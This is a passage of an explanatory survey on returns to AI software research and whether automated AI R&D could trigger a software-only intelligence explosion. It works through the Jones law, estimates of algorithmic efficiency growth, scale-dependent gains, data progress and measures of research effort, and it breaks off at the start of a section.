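# Returns to AI software research and the likelihood of a software-only intelligence explosion

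## The question and the threshold

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve AI faster and faster, with no growth in the stock of computer chips. Whether one could happen depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. In the simplest model, fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, though it may still be quick for a while in the second case.

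Two organisations have done much of the work on r. Forethought, a research nonprofit, studies how very capable AI could affect the world and how to prepare for it. In several papers written with Daniel Eth, Tom Houlden and others, its researcher Tom Davidson has argued that a software-only explosion is a real possibility. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the trends behind AI progress, such as the computing power of large training runs and the rate at which algorithms improve. In 2024 its researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software and drew more cautious conclusions than Forethought does. Forethought's papers rely heavily on these estimates, so much of the disagreement is about what conclusions the same small body of data can support.

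### Software, chips and the loop between them

AI developers can make a better system by using more computing power ("compute"), which they get by buying more chips or waiting for better ones. GPT-3, for example, was basically a larger GPT-2. Developers can also improve the software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count everything other than the hardware as software: the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the quality of the data, fine-tuning after the main training run, prompting, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools or work with other models.

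Some software improvements give the same result for less compute, and others give results that no earlier system could produce. The two kinds overlap, because a developer who learns to train a model with half the compute can either use less compute or train a bigger model. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a gain in efficiency, and its move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as mostly a gain in ability.

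Researchers therefore summarise the state of software in one quantity, software efficiency (A), which is how much AI performance a unit of compute yields. A doubles when the same result needs half the compute. Training efficiency concerns the compute used to build a model, and inference efficiency concerns the compute used to run it. One can improve without the other.

Software improvements can take effect much sooner than chip improvements. A better chip design adds no computing power until the chips are made and installed, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that this takes years. (Davidson and Eth are among that paper's many co-authors, so it is not an independent check on their work.) A better training method or a more efficient way of running a model can be used almost at once. Sceptics of an intelligence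 explosion have often pointed to the slowness of chip-making. The software-only argument is meant to avoid this objection by assuming that chips do not improve at all and that their stock stays fixed. The stock would probably keep growing, so assuming it is fixed is conservative.

Today the loop is mostly open. When AI software doubles in efficiency, the number of human AI researchers doesn't change, and their work speeds up only as much as AI tools help them. Research effort, written E, is the input to AI research, and analysts measure it in researchers, papers, spending, or some mixture of labour and compute. The loop closes when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI can do every task a human AI researcher does. Forethought calls systems that can do this ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". The cognitive labour of research then runs on chips, so if inference efficiency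 doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers to look for the next improvement.

The AI research workforce would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being the small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. A leading company now employs thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, which may well be wrong.

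A jump of that size would speed up research once, but would not by itself make research keep accelerating. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the initial speed-up, which compares the first period of AI-driven progress with the last period of human-driven progress, from acceleration, which concerns what happens afterwards. Progress could become ten times faster and then gradually slow, or become slightly faster and then enter runaway acceleration. The ratio r is relevant only to the acceleration.

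### The example of the papers

Eth and Davidson explain the acceleration with a toy model in which all AI progress comes from writing papers. A single AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. Its writing speed never increases, but enough papers will halve the compute it needs, and then the same chips can run two researchers. The first doubling takes 2 papers and therefore 2 months.

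Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs more papers than the last, and the outcome depends on how many more. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before; in the other, it takes one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
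|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

In the version with 2, 6 and 18 papers, the work triples each time the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. Progress continues but slows, and the tenth doubling would arrive after about 19 years. In the other version, the work grows by half each time the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The total time, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … months, approaches 8 months but never exceeds it. The tenth doubling arrives after about seven and a half months, when the chips hold about a thousand researchers. At 8 months the arithmetic gives infinitely many researchers, which is impossible, so the toy model no longer applies at that point. The useful result is the acceleration before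 then.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions, so diminishing returns alone don't refute the scenario, though people sometimes think they do. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. If each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, the growth in the workforce would offset the added difficulty, and every doubling would take 2 months.

### The Jones law of motion

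Economists had an equation for this balance long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and its descendants can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the equation to software in this form:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

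The growth rate of A is its proportional change per unit of time, (1/A) · dA/dt. Economists often express such rates in log points per year, a continuous measure on which 0.69 is a doubling each year and 1.1 is a tripling. The constant θ sets the general pace, but the two exponents are of more interest here.

β is idea difficulty, or how quickly further improvements get harder to find as software improves. With effort constant, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If β were 0.5, software would improve about 29 per cent more slowly after each doubling.

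λ is the duplication parameter, which describes how far extra researchers working at the same time add to progress. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ were 1, twice the researchers would mean twice the pace. Usually analysts expect less than that, because people repeat each other's experiments, wait for each other's results and get in each other's way. With λ at 0.6, twice the researchers would give a pace about 1.5 times as high.

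Now let AI do all the research. The effort then equals the stock of compute that runs the AI researchers, c, multiplied by how much research each unit of compute yields, which is A:

E = c · A

Putting this into the Jones law gives

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (c · A)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

With the chips fixed, θ and c^λ are constants, and everything depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises, and better software brings faster improvement. If λ is smaller than β, better software brings slower improvement. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two:

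r = λ / β

Growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1, so the debate is about whether r exceeds that threshold. Epoch AI uses the analyst Ajeya Cotra's nicknames for the two outcomes, "foom" when r is above 1 and "fizzle" when it is below. It leaves out the case where r is exactly 1 and growth stays exponential.

The condition does not depend on the constants θ and c. A company with ten times the chips would progress 10^λ times as fast at every moment, but it would be on the same side of the threshold. If r is below 1, only continued growth in chips, which the scenario rules out, could sustain an intelligence explosion.

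Above the threshold, the equation gives hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level and the curve reaches infinity after a finite time, such as the 8 months in the toy example. Davidson and colleagues cite the human population as a rough precedent. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also thought of better ways to farm it, so output more than doubled with each doubling of people. Davidson and colleagues also stress that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens.

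### How long each doubling takes

The same algebra shows how sharp the acceleration would be. Compare one doubling of A with the next. At every point in the later doubling A is twice what it was at the matching point in the earlier one, so the growth rate is 2^(λ − β) times as high and the doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Because β equals λ/r, the exponent β − λ can also be written λ · (1/r − 1). If duplication costs nothing, λ equals 1 and the rule becomes

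length of the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the last doubling

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and dividing by 2 accounts for the doubled workforce. In the toy example, if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, 2^(1/r) is 3 and r is about 0.63. If the number grows by half, 2^(1/r) is 1.5 and r is about 1.71.

Eth and Davidson give two examples in which the first doubling of software takes one month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r at 3, each takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even with r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Progress below the threshold can therefore still be large, and r = 1 does not cleanly separate safety from danger.

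Duplication softens all this in both directions. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the fuller rule

length of the next doubling = 2^(p · (1/r − 1)) × length of the last doubling

where p is the duplication parameter multiplied by the weight of cognitive labour among the inputs to research. (They scale r by the same weight, so the threshold stays at 1.) Their middle assumption for p is 0.3. Take r = 1.2 as an example. With p = 1, the pace of progress doubles after software has doubled 6 times. With p = 0.3 it takes 20 doublings. Two people can thus agree on r, agree that progress will accelerate, and still expect very different years. They could disagree about p for a long time, too, since Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on how much duplication costs.

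### Two definitions of r

Forethought and Epoch define r in different ways. Forethought's Eth and Davidson define it as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever done on the problem. Epoch defines it as the ratio λ/β. It is not obvious that the two definitions are equivalent.

Effort is counted cumulatively because technology builds on everything that came before. A field that doubles its staff overnight does not have technology twice as good the next morning. By this count, 200 people supply twice as much effort in a year as 100 people do.

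The definitions agree when everything grows steadily. Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate g. Software can then grow at a constant rate only if the right-hand side of the Jones law stays constant, which means that the drag from harder ideas must exactly offset the push from extra researchers:

β × (growth rate of A) = λ × g

so that

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × g = r × g

Cumulative effort grows at the same rate g as current effort, because under steady exponential growth the total so far is always the same multiple of the latest year's addition. Each time cumulative effort doubles, software therefore doubles r times, which is how Eth and Davidson define r. Davidson and colleagues also note that if inputs grow at g per cent, outputs grow at g times r per cent.

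Analysts can measure r before any AI system can automate research. If the Jones law holds, it applies to human researchers as well as artificial ones, so an analyst can divide the past growth rate of software by the past growth rate of human effort. If effort doubled every two years and software doubled every year, r would be 2. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) likewise explain that returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

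The definitions of r give different results when effort jumps and λ is below 1. A hundred people working for two years and two hundred people working for one year supply the same cumulative effort, but in the Jones law with λ at 0.6, the larger team gets only about three quarters as much from it. Full automation would be a far larger jump. An r measured during steady growth can still show whether the process is above or below the threshold, because the condition r > 1 is the same under either definition, but it doesn't measure how much of the added labour would be wasted on duplicated work.

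### What the simple model takes for granted

Few people who use this model consider it more than a first approximation. The equation E = c · A holds only if AI does every necessary task. If people still do even a few of them, their part of the effort does not grow as software improves, and the feedback loop is weaker than the algebra implies.

The model also assumes that research needs only cognitive labour. In practice, researchers also need computing power to test ideas by training models, and this experiment compute would not grow with the workforce. How much this slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Epoch AI grants that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if software progress does little to reduce the compute that experiments need.

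The law also assumes that r is constant. Eth and Davidson defend this form partly on theory. They argue that researchers pick the easy ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by a proportion, not a fixed amount, so it makes sense to relate doublings of effort to doublings of quality. They also cite experience curves, in which the cost of a product falls by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Transistors and solar panels have followed such curves for decades, though the curves track cumulative production, not research. Eth and Davidson call most of this evidence speculative or indirect, and they say that a mistake about the form of the law could overturn their analysis. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue. In addition, r cannot stay constant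 for ever, because it must fall below 1 as software nears physical limits.

The last simplification is that the algebra treats better software as more AI researchers of unchanged ability, as in the toy example. Real software progress also makes each researcher more capable, and a thousand mediocre researchers may not match one excellent one. Forethought handles this by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This keeps the equations simple, but nobody can measure that quantity directly.

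The strict argument for E = c · A applies to inference efficiency, because a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers when each one needs less compute. Training efficiency yields better models instead of more of them, so Chan and colleagues must also assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Epoch AI similarly notes that the r = 1 threshold does not always have its usual meaning when A measures something other than inference efficiency. Existing estimates of r for AI research nevertheless use training efficiency, for which better records exist.

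## Measuring how fast AI software improves

To calculate r, an analyst needs to know how fast software efficiency, A, has grown. Nobody can observe A directly, so analysts usually fix a level of performance, find how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years, and count the fall in compute as a gain in software. If a test score took 100 units of compute to reach in one year and 25 units two years later, A quadrupled in two years.

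*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. A is likewise what remains after accounting for compute, so it includes every other source of improvement in AI, such as better training data, along with any errors in the compute figures.

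### From compute savings to a growth rate

If the compute requirement falls by the same proportion every year, its logarithm falls along a straight line:

ln(compute needed) = constant − g · t

Here t is the date in years and g is the growth rate of A in log points per year. In the example above, g is ln(4)/2, or 0.69. A result in the form "x-fold per year" converts to g = ln(x), and a doubling time of T months converts to g = 0.69 × 12/T.

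Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in his February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its weakness is that few models reach any given level of performance, so each line may pass through only a handful of points. In Ho's extreme example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that software improves by a factor of about 240 million (5^12) a year.

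The alternative is to fit one statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and its training data:

L = L₀ + a/N^m + b/D^n

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants to estimate. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the date even if the real ones stay the same:

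effective N = N · e^(g_N · t)  and  effective D = D · e^(g_D · t)

A model from a later year thus performs as if it had more parameters (N) and more training data (D). Training takes roughly 6 · N · D arithmetic operations, so the growth rates of these two effective quantities add up to the growth rate of efficiency: g = g_N + g_D.

This approach uses far more of the data, but the analyst has to assume the shape of the relationship. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues assumed that software improves at a constant exponential rate and that every developer has equally good software at any given date. The second assumption is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

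### The main estimates

The first well-known estimate concerns image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, re-implemented popular public models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 0.54 log points per year. Hernandez and Brown thought this figure might strongly understate progress, because the method can't count the work that first made a new ability possible.

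In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to about a hundred classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or 0.92 log points per year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time was 4 to 25 months.

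The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues did the same for language. It covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, another text collection. The researchers tried around 90 versions of their equation and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 0.99 log points per year (0.58 to 1.85). The ten best versions together gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The study is the source of the estimate of roughly 3-fold a year that most later work on r has used.

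More recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into a single capability scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI reports their main result as 6-fold a year, with intervals from 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. A simpler regression on the data gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons of models gave a central figure of 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

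The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after the main run. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. In these fits, the compute required falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

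All of these estimates concern training, but the feedback loop depends more directly on inference efficiency. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated it in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by tracking the price of getting a fixed score from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. They then removed the part of the price fall due to better chips, about 1.3-fold a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the remaining fall was 3.22-fold a year (1.17 log points) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold. The data come from a small set of models released between April 2024 and November 2025.

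| Source | What became cheaper | Factor per year | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training an image classifier to the 2012 standard | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training an image classifier | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training a language model to a fixed loss | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training a language model to a fixed capability | 6 | 1.79 |
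| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier model's capability | 16 to 60 | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| *The Price of Progress*, as Tadepalli reports it | Running an open-weight model at a fixed score | 3.2 | 1.17 |

The highest figure in the table is more than seven times the lowest, so dividing each by the same growth in research effort would give values of r that differ by the same factor. Ho's best guess for all training, including the later stages, is 10-fold a year (2.3 log points), with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that his guess might change from one day to the next.

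### Why the estimates differ so widely

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which makes it more expensive to build but cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Inference prices can therefore fall because of extra training compute, without any improvement in software. Raw prices for a fixed level of capability have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, so the much smaller figure in *The Price of Progress* depends heavily on what the paper subtracted.

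Sample efficiency, the amount of data a system needs in order to learn something, may have followed a different trend again. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads around 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model is trained on tens or hundreds of trillions. The essay argues that sample efficiency has hardly improved in recent years and that developers have made progress mainly by broadening and improving the data. If so, a model that needs less compute than its predecessor is still no better at learning from few examples, which matters for research because examples there are scarce.

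Catching up with an old model is also easier than building a better one. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of the language model BERT and took about 3 per cent of the compute. Analysts normally count only the compute that went into the small model, so distillation appears as a large gain in software efficiency, even though the small model could not have existed without the large one. Epoch AI points out that, for a developer whose largest training run so far used 10^25 operations, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't make higher ones possible at 10^25 operations. A software-only explosion needs progress at the frontier, so MIRI's catch-up figures are probably a poor guide to it. However, distillation can't fully explain those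 figures, because some of the studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

Benchmarks also complicate measurement because they test different skills, such as predicting Wikipedia text or answering science questions. Developers can also train specifically for popular tests. When they do, the same score no longer reflects the same level of ability, and the measured gain is too large. Ho thinks this calls for only a modest reduction in the estimate, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

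Leaving out post-training, by contrast, biases estimates of progress downward. Post-training is everything a developer does after the main training run on a large body of text, such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. The 2024 language study deliberately excluded it, and later studies capture only part of it, because developers publish little about the compute involved. The gains seem large. One study estimated that most individual techniques improve performance as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and another estimated that the first reasoning models gained the equivalent of about a 10-fold increase on science and mathematics tests. But these are one-time gains, and nobody has a reliable annual rate.

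Finally, almost every study estimates one average rate for a whole period, while the equation behind r describes how growth changes as effort and software change. Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up or slowed after various dates between 2016 and 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, the year of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models). They had too little data to detect a smaller difference, so a constant rate remains an assumption that the evidence is too weak to reject.

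OpenAI has since released something closer to a series in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives internal measurements of how well each model predicts a fixed set of unseen text. Log-perplexity, or loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

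That would make a constant rate of pre-training progress look doubtful, but the series alone isn't enough to determine whether the rate is constant. Loss depends on compute as well as software, so a developer that reaches the same loss as before with a tenth of the compute has improved its software tenfold with no change in the loss. Nobody could calculate A from the series unless OpenAI published the compute used for each point. Mowshowitz also notes that the models may split text into tokens differently and that the held-out sample is small.

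### Gains that grow with scale

The discussion so far assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every model size, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it does not hold for the improvements that mattered most.

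They first took a small modern Transformer and removed its innovations one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM network, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain of the complete modern recipe over the LSTM was only 7.9-fold at that size. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, tokenisation and design, the total stayed under 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold gain by 2023.

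The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute rose, so its advantage widened: the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But a Transformer without its later refinements improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, which shows that those refinements behave like fixed multipliers.

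The widening follows from the shape of the curves. Suppose that each network's removable loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent s_T for the Transformer and s_L for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute advantage of a Transformer trained with compute C:

advantage = constant × C^(s_T/s_L − 1)

If s_T is larger than s_L, the advantage grows whenever C grows, though nobody has invented anything new.

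Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 2023 levels of compute and attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Another 3.7-fold comes from the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. All other changes contribute 2.6-fold. Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms.

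The measured rate of software improvement depends on the model used as the baseline. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Suppose a sequence of models grows at this rate, and all are Transformers with the same efficient "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Measured against an LSTM, their software would appear to improve by 63 per cent a year. The same models would show a constant 2-fold gain over an ordinary Transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

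These results extrapolate from LSTM runs that used fewer than 10^17 operations to models trained with 10^22 or more. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, and the researchers ran no experiments on data or on anything invented after 2023. Their basic point is still hard to dismiss, partly because Ho and colleagues had warned of it. Ho's team had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they said that recent innovations might do little for small models.

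### What scale-dependence means when compute is fixed

In a software-only explosion, training compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues contrast two simple models of what happens then. In the conventional one, with T for training compute,

capability = A × T

and better software raises capability without limit. In an extreme version of scale-dependence,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that T stays at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 achieves nothing until more compute arrives. AI researchers could then produce brilliant algorithms that no one can use.

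Scale also affects which algorithms researchers discover. A method that helps only in large models looks unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with limited compute may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow both the discovery and the use of new algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers looked for methods that work better with more compute because they expected to have more each year. If compute had stayed constant, developers might have looked for methods that work with a fixed amount of compute, and found them. Ho is sceptical, and asks why nobody has found such methods already if they are easy to find. He now considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into software progress, but doesn't think the bottleneck rules one out.

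In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as possible on fixed data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds gains consistent with about 1.6-fold a year, or 0.48 log points a year, between 2019 and 2026. None of the contest's innovations clearly depends on scale, so progress is possible at a fixed model size, at roughly half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field. But contestants can tune their tricks to one small model and one target, and the contest's founder says that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models.

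Tadepalli uses a much lower figure, 0.09 log points per year, for progress that doesn't depend on scale. This spreads the 2.6-fold gain left after removing the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction over 2012 to 2023. It is too low as an estimate of progress with compute fixed, because a scale-dependent invention still brings a gain at any given scale, and compute has to grow only for that gain to widen. At 10^18 operations, Gundlach puts the total improvement from 2012 to 2023, including the Transformer, at 155-fold, or 0.46 log points per year. At 10^16 operations, the earlier experiments show an improvement of about 20-fold, or 0.27 log points per year. Nobody has measured the equivalent at the scale of today's largest models.

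Tadepalli averages the 0.09 figure with three of the estimates in the table, giving half the weight to inference prices, to get 0.92 log points per year with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. This average excludes the much faster estimates from MIRI and the combined benchmarks. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

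### How much of it is better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks look fairly similar. Growing scale could explain this, as could developers' use of far better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because much of what they call algorithmic progress belongs under data. He says he is fairly sure of this from experience but offers no detailed evidence.

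Epoch AI offers some circumstantial evidence for the importance of better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. Capabilities also improved over the year before Ho's survey without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Ho and colleagues' statistical model attributed most of the efficiency gain to data, but this result is inconclusive because small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it and the model can't separate better data from better use of the same data.

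GPT-2 shows how hard it is to separate the gains from better text from the gains from using text better. The engineer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a reading test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational web pages, and he estimates that the original used 100 billion. For the smallest version, he needed about a tenth of the original's tokens. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten times or more, which is wasteful, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout. Gundlach guesses that better text alone accounted for a 2-fold to 4-fold gain, and that the rest came from knowing how much text to use and not repeating it. Adding the full data gain to the speedrun raises its rate of improvement from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year. Even this may overstate the benefit of the newer data, since educational pages may simply resemble the reading test.

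Past studies compared models that differed in both their algorithms and their data, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of changes that always occurred together. Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025 to run a controlled experiment instead. Researchers would train models with old algorithms on new data, with new algorithms on old data, and so on, to see which change saves more compute.

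Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site in September 2026. Their model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with several years of improvements to the network and the training procedure. Their datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program trained to predict which text would help a model. Patel and Han write that a "naive interpretation" of the result is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering and that work on the models mattered much less. The experiment is small and covers only pre-training, so it can't show whether the balance is the same at the frontier. The balance may well be different there if data gains also grow with scale,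 as Gundlach suspects.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes an explosion less likely. Ho and Whitfill thought a large role for data could lower the odds, because automated researchers can devise algorithms quickly on a fixed stock of chips but can't speed up the human experts who write examples, or the years of real work that some data would have to record. In a later survey, Ho raised the opposite possibility. If the bottleneck is the compute needed to exploit scale-dependent algorithms, progress through data might avoid it, and AI systems could perhaps build better practice tasks for their successors without more chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion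 but not stop it from accelerating.

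## Measuring how much research effort went in

r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it depends on how fast effort grew, not on how much there was. A count that misses nine researchers in ten still gives the right growth rate if the number missed grows at the same rate as the number counted. But overestimating how fast effort grew gives too low an r, and vice versa.

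Analysts have to choose a measure of research effort by judgement, because fitting the Jones law to data often doesn't identify a best one. Ideally, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), one would try several measures and keep the one that makes the law fit best. But the paper reports that often no measure fits significantly better than setting λ to 0, which would mean that effort has no effect on progress.

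### Authors and papers

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish log their tests of proposed changes, so Erdil and colleagues could measure research effort by the number of tests. Few fields have such a record, so for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, they used estimates of the number of unique authors publishing relevant work, according to Epoch AI. Publication records are public, go back decades and include universities as well as companies. But someone who wrote one minor paper counts as much as a full-time researcher, and people disappear from the count if their employer stops publishing.

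Ho and Whitfill instead counted papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, using its topic codes for deep learning, computer vision and natural language processing (the field that includes language models). They reasoned that productive researchers publish more, so counting papers gives them more weight. Chan and colleagues describe this measure as a count of unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill write in their appendix that they counted papers. The count depends on publishing habits, so measured effort rises if researchers start dividing the same work into more papers. Ho and Whitfill also concede that much AI research consists of people training models, which a count of papers doesn't represent directly.

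Both counts depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the field. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues could justify counting only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, this choice makes a large difference to the measured growth rate, because a narrow count starts from a lower base. If 20 newcomers join a team of 10, the team triples in size, but the same 20 people increase a wider field of 1,000 by only 2 per cent.

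### Ideas from outside the count

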